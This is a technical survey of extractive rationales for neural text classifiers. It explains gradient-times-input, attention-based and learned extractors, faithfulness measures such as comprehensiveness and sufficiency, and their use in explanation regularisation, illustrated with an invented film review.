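# Machine rationales from gradients, attention and learned extractors: faithfulness and use in training

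## What machine rationales are and how they are judged

A machine rationale is the set of input words that an extraction method marks as having led to a text model's prediction. The model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or hateful and harmless online posts. A neural classifier outputs only a category and a probability, so extraction methods try to show how it reached them by pointing to words in the text. Researchers often call these rationales "extractive" because they consist of the text's own words, unlike explanations that a model writes in new sentences.

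Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced the idea in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They asked annotators to highlight the phrases that justified each film review's label, and called these highlights rationales. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a model to choose the phrases itself, without using human highlights. It learned to pick short, coherent pieces of text that were enough to produce the same prediction. Researchers have since taken machine rationales from gradients, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to each word; attention weights, which control how a Transformer network mixes information between words; and learned extractors, which are networks trained to score words. Other methods delete words one at a time, but they typically need a fresh run of the model for every word.

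### From scores to a highlight

Take a short invented review of 20 words:

> Review by Ellen Marsh. The plot drags in places, but the acting is superb and the ending moved me deeply.

Models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each word here counts as one token and punctuation doesn't count, which keeps the arithmetic simple. A classifier labels the review positive with a probability of 0.92.

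*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) defines an extractor as a function that takes the model, the text and the predicted class, and returns a score for how strongly each token influenced the prediction. Suppose "superb" scores 0.30, "moved" 0.18, "deeply" 0.11 and "but" 0.08, with every other word lower. The usual way to turn scores into a highlight is to keep the top k% of tokens. Keeping 10% of this review marks "superb" and "moved", and keeping 20% adds "deeply" and "but". Somebody has to choose k, because the scores do not determine it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, sets k for each dataset to the average length of the human highlights.

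A person justifying the positive label might highlight "the acting is superb" and "the ending moved me deeply", nine words in all. Three of the four words in the 20% machine rationale are among those nine, so its precision is 0.75 (three of four) and its recall is 0.33 (three of nine). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.46. For raw scores, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well an extractor ranks the human's words above the others across all cutoffs.

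People differ in what they highlight. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything, and one marked about 5 phrases per review while another marked about 11. Of the first annotator's phrases, 91% were also marked, at least in part, by at least one other annotator, but the first annotator marked only 40% of the second's. In four cases, one annotator highlighted a phrase as support for a positive label and another highlighted it as support for a negative label. Consistent highlighting is even harder for hate speech, where *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.49 between annotators' highlights in one widely used English dataset, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A machine rationale that scores poorly against one person's highlights might score better against another's.

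### Faithfulness and plausibility

Agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, or how convincing a rationale is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the rationale reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping the two strictly separate, and the invented review shows why.

Suppose the training data held dozens of reviews by Ellen Marsh, nearly all positive, and the classifier learned to label a text positive whenever that name appears. An extractor that marks "superb", "moved" and "deeply" then gives a plausible but unfaithful rationale, while one that marks "Ellen Marsh" gives a faithful rationale that few people would accept as a reason to call a film good. The implausible rationale is more useful because it exposes a fault that somebody can fix. Real collections carry some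 of this risk. The 2,000 reviews that Zaidan and colleagues used came from 312 authors, with at most 20 reviews per author in each category, which limits how much a classifier can gain by recognising a reviewer.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful rationale may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning. They also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade its rationales would not need them.

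Measuring whether rationales help people does not show whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no extractor to be perfectly faithful, because any summary of a large network loses information, so they call for measures of how faithful a rationale is.

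### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Nobody can directly observe a neural network's true reasons, so most tests of faithfulness change the input and measure how the output changes. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two such measures that have become standard. Here p(x) is the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full text x, and r is the set of tokens in the rationale. The class stays fixed even if the shortened text would lead the model to predict another one.

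Comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

Sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability when the rationale's words are deleted. If those words mattered, the probability should fall, so a higher score counts as more faithful. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. If they were enough for the prediction, the probability should barely change, so a lower sufficiency score counts as more faithful, despite its name.

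Suppose the classifier's probability for "positive" is 0.92 on the full review, 0.55 when "superb", "moved", "deeply" and "but" are deleted, and 0.88 when the input is only those four words. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37 and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. The table compares this classifier with a second one that relies on the reviewer's name. All the probabilities are invented.

| What the classifier relies on | Rationale | Full text | Rationale deleted | Rationale alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
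|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment words | superb, moved, deeply, but | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Reviewer's name | superb, moved, deeply, but | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Reviewer's name | Review, by, Ellen, Marsh | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.03 |

The same four sentiment words score well for one classifier and badly for the other, as they should on a measure of faithfulness. A plausibility score would be the same in the first two rows.

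Either measure can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when the model grows more confident after the rationale is removed, and sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident on the rationale alone than on the whole text. DeYoung and colleagues also average the results over cuts at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens to avoid depending on a single cut, and they report what random scores would achieve on the same model. This baseline matters because the values mean little by themselves. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that sufficiency is useful for ranking extractors, but that what counts as a high or low score in absolute terms remains vague.

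The two measures can also rank the same rationales in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model that reads four features. Rescaled to probabilities, its output is 1.00 when all four are present, and adding a feature never lowers it. Features 2 and 3 alone give 0.35, and features 3 and 4 alone give 0.30, so {2, 3} is the better rationale on sufficiency, at 0.65 against 0.70 (lower is better). But deleting 2 and 3 leaves 0.25, while deleting 3 and 4 leaves only 0.05, so {3, 4} is better on comprehensiveness, at 0.95 against 0.75 (higher is better). Extractors that do best on different measures may therefore be solving different problems. A separate worry is that texts with words deleted are unlike anything in the model's training data.

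### Inside a Transformer classifier

Most experiments on these extractors use classifiers of the type that *BERT (2018)* introduced. BERT is a Transformer that first learns to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides, then learns a particular task from labelled examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models (2026)* still covers BERT among its fast classifiers, and Muscato and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on it, although much larger models that generate text now attract most of the interest.

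The network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that it learned during training. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer replaces the vector at every position with a new one that draws on the other positions, and attention does the mixing. From each position's vector the layer calculates a query, a key and a value, which are three further vectors. *Attention Is All You Need (2017)* gives the rule for combining them:

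weight of position j for position i = softmax over j of (query of i · key of j) / √d

new vector for position i = sum over j of (weight of j × value of j)

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. An attention weight of 0.30 on "superb" means 30% of the average comes from the value at that word's position. A layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, according to *What Does BERT Look At? (2019)*, so a single text produces 144 tables of attention weights. Above the first layer, the vector at the position of "superb" already contains information from the words around it.

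BERT also adds a token that doesn't represent a word, the classification token, to the start of every text. A small output layer, the classification head, turns this token's final-layer vector into class probabilities. Muscato and colleagues use the attention weights from this token to each word as one version of their attention-based machine rationales.

A gradient is a list of derivatives. An extractor uses derivatives that describe how much the score of a class would change if each number in a word's embedding changed very slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes them for all the words at once. Training also uses gradients, but these are derivatives of the network's error, or loss, with respect to its internal parameters, which the training procedure then adjusts to reduce the loss.

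### Rationales as a training signal

Once a rationale is a list of numbers, it can go into the loss. The most common use is explanation regularisation, which trains a classifier so that its machine rationales come to resemble human ones. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, write the general form as

loss = task loss + λ × rationale loss

where the task loss penalises wrong labels, the rationale loss measures the distance between the machine rationale and the human one, and λ is a weight that the researcher picks. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. The machine rationale here explains the correct class, since that is what the human highlight justifies. Joshi and colleagues compare six ways to measure the distance; the simplest is the average absolute difference per token.

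In a four-word version of the invented review, "plot drags acting superb", the attention weights are 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. A person has highlighted "acting superb", so the target weights are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, split evenly between the highlighted words. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0, and their average, 0.20, is the rationale loss. With a task loss of 0.08 and λ = 1, the total loss is 0.28. If the attention weight on "drags" moves to "acting" and the task loss stays the same, the rationale loss drops to 0.05 and the total to 0.13.

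Researchers hope that a classifier trained this way will rely on the words people consider relevant, and will therefore perform better on texts from a different source than its training data. Human highlights are needed only during training. The extractor whose output enters the loss is called the guided extractor. It must be differentiable, and it must take little compute because training runs it on every example. However, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, point out that the guided extractor may learn to produce human-looking highlights while the classifier goes on using other words. In the four-word example, the attention weights could move to "acting" without making the prediction depend more on that word.

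Machine rationales can also serve as training targets. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. The student receives texts with the teacher's predicted labels, right or wrong, and the tokens that an extractor marked for each prediction. Training either pulls the student's attention towards those tokens or has the student predict them as a second task alongside the label. The student then labels new texts without rationales. The paper measures success by simulation accuracy, the share of new texts on which student and teacher give the same label, and compares the result with that of a student trained without rationales.

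Withholding the rationales at test time prevents the student from using them as a code for the teacher's answer. For example, an extractor could mark the first word of every negative review and the second word of every positive one. A student given these marks at test time could infer the teacher's answer from their position, without having learned anything about how the teacher works.

### Different extractors mark different words

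Both uses require choosing an extractor, and different extractors select different tokens. Pruthi and colleagues compared the top 10% of tokens under several methods on sentiment analysis. Gradient times input, the gradient-based extractor that most of the training experiments use, shared 17% of its tokens with attention, compared with the 10% expected from random selection.

Two extractors can disagree without either being wrong. A review full of praise may contain several sets of words that would each be enough to support the prediction, and the extractors might find different ones. But an auditor checking whether a classifier relies on reviewers' names needs to know which highlight to believe. A training procedure acts on whichever scores it receives, and a learned extractor's scores also depend on what its designers trained it to produce. We therefore need to know how well gradients,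 attention and learned extractors each describe what a classifier does, and what a model learns when its training loss contains rationales from each.

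## How gradient times input and attention score a token

### Estimating a token's contribution from its gradient

Extractors that remove tokens one at a time must run the classifier n + 1 times for a text of n tokens, as Bastings and Filippova point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020). Gradient times input needs only one run and one backward pass to estimate the effect of removing each token.

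Write f for the classifier's score for the predicted class, xᵢ for the embedding of token i, and gᵢ for the gradient of f with respect to that embedding. If the embedding changes by a small amount d, then

new score ≈ f + gᵢ · d

where the dot product multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the results. Replacing the embedding with zeros is one way to remove a token, and it means d = −xᵢ. The drop in the score is then

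f − (score with xᵢ set to zero) ≈ gᵢ · xᵢ

The right-hand side is the token's gradient-times-input score. It is a first-order estimate because it uses the slope at the actual text and treats that slope as constant all the way to zero.

This assumption holds for a linear function. Suppose two tokens have one-number embeddings, a = 3 and b = 1, and the output is f = 2a − b = 5. The gradients are 2 and −1, so the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and −1 × 1 = −1. Setting a to zero does lower the output by 6, and setting b to zero raises it by 1. The scores also add up to the output, 6 − 1 = 5, so each is that token's share of it. Researchers call this property conservation or completeness.

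The score f is usually the logit, the raw number for a class before the softmax turns it into a probability. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) leave out the final softmax for all but one of the methods they compare. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p equals the gradient of the difference between the two logits, multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.074 at p = 0.92 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. It doesn't change the order of the tokens, but it shrinks their scores as the classifier grows more confident. This matters if a training loss compares the raw scores with a human highlight.

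### Saturation and integrated gradients

The estimate fails where the function flattens out. Suppose f = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1. The sum is 2, so the output stays at 1 when either number changes a little. Both gradients are zero and so are both scores, although removing both tokens lowers the output to 0. Removing one token at a time would miss them too, because the other token keeps the output at 1. A review that contains both "superb" and "moved me deeply" could have this effect on a classifier. Bastings and Filippova call the problem saturation and note that gradients can get close to zero when a function fits its data well.

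Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline, such as a text whose embeddings are all zero, and moves to the actual text in m equal steps:

score of token i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · average of gᵢ at the m points b + (k/m)(x − b), for k = 1 to m

In the formula, b is the baseline. In the example, a and b are the inputs for the two tokens, and the path runs from a = b = 0 to a = b = 1. Each gradient is 1 on the first half of the path, where the sum is below 1, and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, so each token scores 0.5. The two scores add up to the change in the output. The result is less accurate with few steps. Five steps give 0.4 per token, and 51 steps give 0.49.

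Integrated gradients needs m backward passes instead of one, which is a serious obstacle in training. It also requires choosing a baseline. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) leave the method out of their comparison in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, partly because the right answer is unknown in ordinary use, so there is nothing to tune the settings against. They add that the common all-zero baseline may not be the best.

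### Dot product, norm and sign

A token's gradient has as many numbers as its embedding, and an extractor has to reduce them to one score. It can take the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, or it can take the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector), which leaves out the embedding. Bastings and Filippova describe the norm as a measure of sensitivity (how much the output would change if the token changed) and the dot product as a measure of saliency (how much the token, as it stands, adds to the output).

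A token's gradient times input score can differ sharply from its gradient norm. If the token's embedding is (0.5, −1.0) and its gradient is (0.4, 0.2), the dot product is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, while the gradient norm is about 0.45. Pruthi and colleagues treat the two as separate extractors, and in their sentiment experiments the top 10% of tokens under each overlapped by only 27%. The gradient norm overlapped more with attention, at 30%, than gradient times input did.

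Only the dot product has a sign, and a negative score marks a word that counts against the prediction. Suppose that, for a positive prediction, "superb" scores 0.30, "drags" −0.25 and "moved" 0.18. Keeping the two highest scores gives "superb" and "moved", the evidence for the prediction. Keeping the two largest absolute values gives "superb" and "drags", the words with the most influence in either direction. Deleting "drags" should make the classifier more confident, so a rationale that includes it would tend to do worse on comprehensiveness. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) rank tokens by signed score when adding them to an empty text, and by absolute value when pruning tokens that should have little effect.

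Signed scores also make it easy to score whole words. If the tokeniser splits "superb" into two pieces, the word's score is the sum of the two pieces' scores. Arras and colleagues point out that gradient norms can be meaningfully added only in some forms, such as the sum of absolute values or the squared length.

Gradient times input can do much worse than the norm, although in theory it seems the better choice because it estimates a contribution. Arras and colleagues gave language models sentences that call for a singular or plural verb and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. With BERT, the norm succeeded in 78% of cases and gradient times input in 29%, compared with 8% for random scores. With the small version of GPT-2, gradient times input did no better than random. The test relies on the assumption that the models use the subject to choose the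 verb, which seems safe enough because Arras and colleagues counted only cases where the models chose correctly.

### What layer normalisation and attention do to the scores

Ali and colleagues trace much of the trouble to two parts of the Transformer. One is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation to keep values in a steady range across many layers. It turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1), so scaling its whole input up or down changes nothing later in the network. The gradient-times-input scores sum to the slope of the output as that input is scaled, so they must add up to roughly zero.

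Ali and colleagues prove that the scores below a normalisation step sum to ε / (ε + variance) times the sum of the scores above it, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, only about a millionth of the total remains. Transformers normalise each position's vector separately, so the products can cancel within a single token's dot product and leave it near zero even if the token matters a lot. Taking a norm avoids this cancellation, which may partly explain why it did better on the verbs.

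The other part is the attention head. Each token affects a head's output by supplying a value and by helping to set the weights that determine how much each value contributes. The head multiplies the values by the weights, and gradient times input counts a product twice. If f = a × b with a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6, but each input scores 6 and the total is 12. Each score correctly estimates the effect of removing that one input, since removing either takes the output to zero, but the scores are too large as shares of the output. Ali and colleagues show that in a real head the error depends on how the attention scores vary together with the token vectors, so some heads count for too much in the final rationale and others for too little.

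Their correction is to treat the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass, then compute gradient times input as usual. This takes no longer than the original method. It is equivalent to a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that distribute the output backwards, layer by layer, while trying to keep the total constant.

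To test the correction, they replaced every token in a text with a blank, restored the real tokens in order of score, highest first, and measured how quickly the correct class became probable. On short film-review sentences, random order scored 0.664, plain gradient times input 0.847 and the corrected version 0.908. Nearly all of the gain came from layer normalisation, since fixing that alone gave 0.907, while fixing attention alone gave 0.855. They also applied the corrected method to a public sentiment classifier and found the same kind of fault that the invented classifier had with Ellen Marsh: names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed its predictions towards positive, while "castro" pushed them towards negative.

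If the attention weights are held fixed, the rationale leaves out how the network arrived at them. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, includes that computation. It splits the score of a product equally between its inputs, so that a × b = 6 gives 3 to each, and it passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Arras and colleagues later showed that AttnLRP, too, amounts to gradient times input with a few modified steps. In their verb test on a Llama model with about one billion parameters, AttnLRP put the subject in the top two 88% of the time, compared with 69% for the method of Ali and colleagues. On GPT-2, AttnLRP scored 71% and the method of Ali and colleagues 74%, and Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal.

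The equal split also has a theoretical flaw. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that it violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function should receive the same scores. For example, if a network multiplies a by b and then by c, c gets half of the score and a and b get a quarter each. If another network multiplies b by c first, a gets half.

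*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) found another gap in earlier LRP methods. They gave no score to the information about word order, which a Transformer needs as well as the words themselves, so part of the total was missing.

These corrections have had little influence on the training experiments so far. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, use standard gradient times input from a software package.

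### Reading a rationale off the attention weights

Attention needs no backward pass, because the classifier already computes the weights when it makes a prediction. It computes many weights for each token, so Pruthi et al. and Ferreira et al. both reduce them to one score per token. They take the weights that the classification token gives to the other tokens in the final layer and average them over the heads. If one head gives "superb" 0.6 and "moved" 0.1, and a second head gives them 0.0 and 0.3, "superb" scores 0.3 and "moved" scores 0.2.

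This choice makes some sense because the classification head reads only the classification token's final vector, and the final layer's attention weights control the last transfer of information into it. However, these weights don't reflect the information that the token collected in earlier layers. The final vector still carries that information because each layer adds its result to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

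Attention weights are never negative, so a weight of 0.3 on "drags" doesn't show whether the word supported the positive prediction or counted against it. Achtibat and colleagues also note that the weights are not specific to a class. An extractor based on them highlights the same words whether someone asks why the review might be positive or why it might be negative.

### Large weights on short vectors

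An attention head multiplies each position's weight by its value vector, so the weight alone doesn't determine how much a position contributes. If one token has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2.0, their contributions are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40. The attention rationale ranks the first token far ahead, although the second contributes five times as much.

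Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose measuring the length of the weighted vector instead:

contribution of position j to position i = length of (weight of j × transformed value of j)

The transformed value is the value vector after the head's output matrix, which converts it back to the format the rest of the network uses. They measured the lengths of these transformed values on 992 Wikipedia passages, using a BERT model that had not yet been trained for a particular task. The lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, much less than in the example above, but in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

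Attention weight and vector length are negatively correlated mainly for a few special tokens. The rank correlation was −0.69 for the separator token, which marks the end of a passage in BERT inputs, −0.34 for the classification token, and −0.25 for commas and full stops. For all other tokens it was close to zero, at −0.06. An attention rationale is therefore most misleading about separators and punctuation. For ordinary words, the weights omit vector length, which varies independently of them, but they are not systematically wrong. Common words also tend to have shorter vectors, which the weights do not reflect.

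### Attention sinks

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when the text contains nothing useful to that head. The head can still contribute almost nothing if most of its weight falls on a position with a very short value vector. Researchers call these positions attention sinks. In BERT the sink is usually the separator token, and Kobayashi and colleagues interpret their results as support for the idea that attending to it lets a head contribute almost nothing. In models that generate text, the sink is often the first token.

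Sinks leave little weight for the words that a rationale has to rank. Suppose the classification and separator tokens together receive 0.80, "superb" receives 0.08, "drags" 0.06 and the remaining words 0.06. Dropping the special tokens and rescaling gives "superb" 0.40 and "drags" 0.30. This widens the gap between the two words from 0.02 to 0.10, even though the gap may only be noise. Full stops and commas can also act as sinks, and dropping the special tokens does not remove them.

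The problem also affects explanation regularisation, where the target weights lie entirely on the highlighted words. If the loss covers every position, any weight on a separator counts as an error, even though that weight has almost no effect on the prediction. The easiest way to reduce the loss may be to move weight off the separators, which need not change what the classifier relies on.

More elaborate methods can also score sinks highly. ALTI-Logit, which traces a model's logit back to the input tokens while treating the attention weights as fixed, did best on GPT-2 in Arras and colleagues' verb test. But in their Llama examples, it gave high importance to the beginning-of-text token, while AttnLRP concentrated on the subject.

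### Different weights, same output

Different attention weights can sometimes produce the same output from a head. Suppose three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a weighted average of 2.0, and so do the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token looks most important under the first set of weights and least important under the second, but the rest of the network receives the same value from the head in both cases.

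Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that when a text is long enough, a head's attention weights can change without changing its output. The head's value vectors have a fixed number of dimensions, 64 in the base version of BERT. Keeping the output the same therefore imposes at most 64 conditions on the weights, and keeping their sum at one adds another. A text of 128 tokens has 128 weights for each position, so there are at least 63 independent ways to change them without affecting the output. The weights must also stay positive, which they do if the changes are small enough.

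Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that this proof ignores how the network produces the weights. The network computes them from queries and keys, which also have a limited number of dimensions, so it may be unable to produce many of the alternatives. They conclude that the weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues claimed, though still not always unique. The problem also depends on the length of the text. It does not arise for the 20-word invented review, but it could for a film review of several hundred words.

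Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and call what is left effective attention. In BERT, this removed the usual peak on the separator token in the middle layers. Some effective weights can be negative, so they can no longer be read as shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a variant whose weights are positive and sum to one.

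The implications for rationales are debatable. The head computed one particular set of weights, and that set isn't false just because others exist. But a high weight is weak evidence that a token mattered if a low one would have worked equally well. Researchers have also tested this directly by replacing the weights in trained classifiers.

### Mixed positions and attention rollout

Because every layer mixes information between positions, a large final-layer weight on "superb" may reflect the influence of another word. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing with gradients and found that a token's share of the vector at its own position falls steadily with depth, although it usually remains the largest. Most of the rest comes from nearby words. An attention rationale may therefore identify roughly the right part of the text but the wrong word.

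Attention rollout tries to undo the mixing by following the weights back through all the layers. It averages each layer's weights over the heads to get one table A, with a row for each position. Half of each row then goes to the position itself, to represent the information that it carries over from the layer below:

adjusted table = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × I

where I is the identity matrix, the table in which each position gives all its weight to itself. Multiplying the adjusted tables from the top layer to the bottom gives the total weight that flows from each input token to each final position, and the classification token's row is the rationale.

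Take two layers and three positions: the classification token, "acting" and "superb". In the top layer, the classification token gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after the adjustment. The bottom layer's adjusted table is:

| Position | From classification token | From "acting" | From "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "acting" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
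| "superb" | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The rollout score for "acting" is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.24. For "superb" it is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28. The final layer alone ranks "acting" well ahead of "superb", but rollout scores "superb" higher because 40% of the final layer's input from the "acting" position came from "superb".

Rollout accounts only for mixing. It still ignores the value vectors, weights every head equally and gives the same scores for every class. It also assumes an even split between old and new information, although the real proportions vary between positions and layers. Achtibat and colleagues describe its results as noisy, and in the token-restoring test by Ali and colleagues it was barely better than final-layer attention on short film-review sentences.

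### ALTI and DecompX

Two further methods replace the attention weights with measured contributions. ALTI starts from the fact that, with the weights and the normalisation divisor held fixed, the output of an attention block is a sum of vectors, one from each position. These vectors take in the values, the output matrix, the carried-over information and layer normalisation. ALTI then asks how much of the total each vector accounts for:

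contribution of j = |y| − |y − yⱼ|, or zero if this is negative

Here y is the block's output, yⱼ is the part from position j, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute values. If y = (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 0), the contributions are 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 − 3 = 1, or 75% and 25%. ALTI puts these percentages into a matrix for each layer and multiplies the matrices, as rollout does.

It leaves out the feed-forward networks, the other main component of each layer, which transform each position's vector separately. DecompX includes them. It also keeps the vector at each position split into one part per input token through every layer, so it doesn't need to multiply tables. When the classification head is included, its scores have a sign and refer to a particular class, like those of gradient times input.

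The extra detail takes a lot of memory because a text of 500 tokens has 500 positions with 500 parts each, or 250,000 vectors per layer. Ferreira and colleagues could not run ALTI or DecompX on full-length film reviews, even with two texts at a time on a large graphics processor, so they use both methods only to analyse classifiers after training. For training, they use final-layer attention, rollout or gradient times input. They call final-layer attention a local method because it describes one layer, and the others global because they cover the whole network.

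### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a formula meeting two popular requirements, completeness and linearity, need not solve all these problems. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated gradients meets both requirements, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. For any reasonably flexible class of models, including neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing for answering questions about how the model would behave if its input changed.

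Two models that each take a single input show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1. As the input increases from 0 to 1, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Both outputs change by 1 in total, so a complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both models. Yet lowering the input slightly from 1 would reduce the first model's output and increase the second's.

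The theorems do not cover gradient times input or attention weights, because neither is complete. In the saturation example, the gradient times input scores added up to 0 when the output had changed by 1, and attention weights add up to one whatever the output is. That doesn't make either extractor reliable. Gradient times input would give the right answer for the two models above, with scores of 1 and −2, because the question was about the effect of a small change, which is exactly what the gradient measures. If the question is what happens when a word is removed, gradient times input can miss the effect entirely, as it did with two tokens that were each sufficient. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then, where possible, answering it by running the model on changed inputs.

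## How learned extractors are trained and what they can hide

Gradient times input and attention weights come from fixed formulas, so training a classifier also determines its rationales. A learned extractor has its own parameters, and which words it marks depends on the loss used to train them. Some researchers train the extractor together with a classifier that reads only the marked words. Others train it to copy a slower extractor, or train it alongside a classifier that still reads the full text.

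### Select-then-predict models

Lei and colleagues use two networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector takes the whole text as input and gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale, and a random draw then keeps or drops each word. The predictor receives only the kept words and outputs a label. Both networks are trained to make that label correct.

The selector could do this by passing on the whole text, so the loss also includes a penalty. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, use its most common form:

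penalty = λ₁ × |share of words selected − s| + λ₂ × number of switches between selected and unselected words

Here s is a target length. With s = 0.10, any two words of the 20-word invented review satisfy the first term exactly. Selecting "superb" and "moved" takes four switches, while selecting "moved me" takes two, so the second term penalises scattered words more than phrases.

The selector is hard to train because a yes-or-no draw has no useful gradient. Lei and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and many later models use Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to the draw. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still uses the "straight-through" version of Gumbel-softmax, which makes yes-or-no selections but computes gradients from the smooth approximation.

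FRESH, which Jain and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids joint training. It starts with an ordinary classifier, scores the words with an existing extractor and keeps the high-scoring ones. A separate network can learn to reproduce these selections, and a new classifier then learns the task from the selected words alone.

Hiding most of the text can greatly reduce accuracy. Chan and colleagues tested a version of FRESH that selects words directly using integrated gradients. On SST, a dataset of short film-review sentences, its accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary classifier. On CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, accuracy fell from 63.6% to 24.8%, close to guessing among five answers. On full-length film reviews, F1 fell by only about one point, perhaps because reviewers repeat their verdict in long reviews.

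### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Researchers often call these models faithful by construction. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) gives the usual argument that the selected words must be responsible for the classification because the classifier sees only the rationale.

The predictor receives only the words the selector picks, so it can't use the others. This also makes the sufficiency score zero, as Chan and colleagues report for FRESH on all five of their datasets. But the score would be zero whichever words the selector picked, so it doesn't measure whether the selection was good. Chan and colleagues add that the design does not guarantee comprehensiveness, since the words left out might have supported the same label.

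The larger problem is that the selector has access to the whole text and can encode its own answer in the words it selects. For example, it could select "the" in every positive review and "and" in every negative one. The predictor would learn what each word stands for, and together they would classify the reviews almost perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues avoid this risk by withholding rationales at test time.

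This arrangement can even lower the training loss. If the selector passes on "superb", the predictor might give the positive class a probability of 0.90, because a few negative reviews also call an actor superb. The task loss is then −ln 0.90 ≈ 0.11. Passing on "the" could raise the probability to 0.99 and lower the loss to about 0.01, while the length penalty stays the same. The rationale for the invented review would be the single word "the". Only that word influenced the predictor, but "superb" and "moved me deeply" influenced the selector, and the highlight omits them.

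A code can also use plausible words. A selector could pick "acting" in positive reviews and "plot" in negative ones, and readers would probably accept both as sensible rationales. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) draws on Jacovi and Goldberg to argue that an explanation should also match its social attribution, meaning the reasoning people take it to express. Someone who sees "acting" highlighted assumes the review's comments on the acting led to the label.

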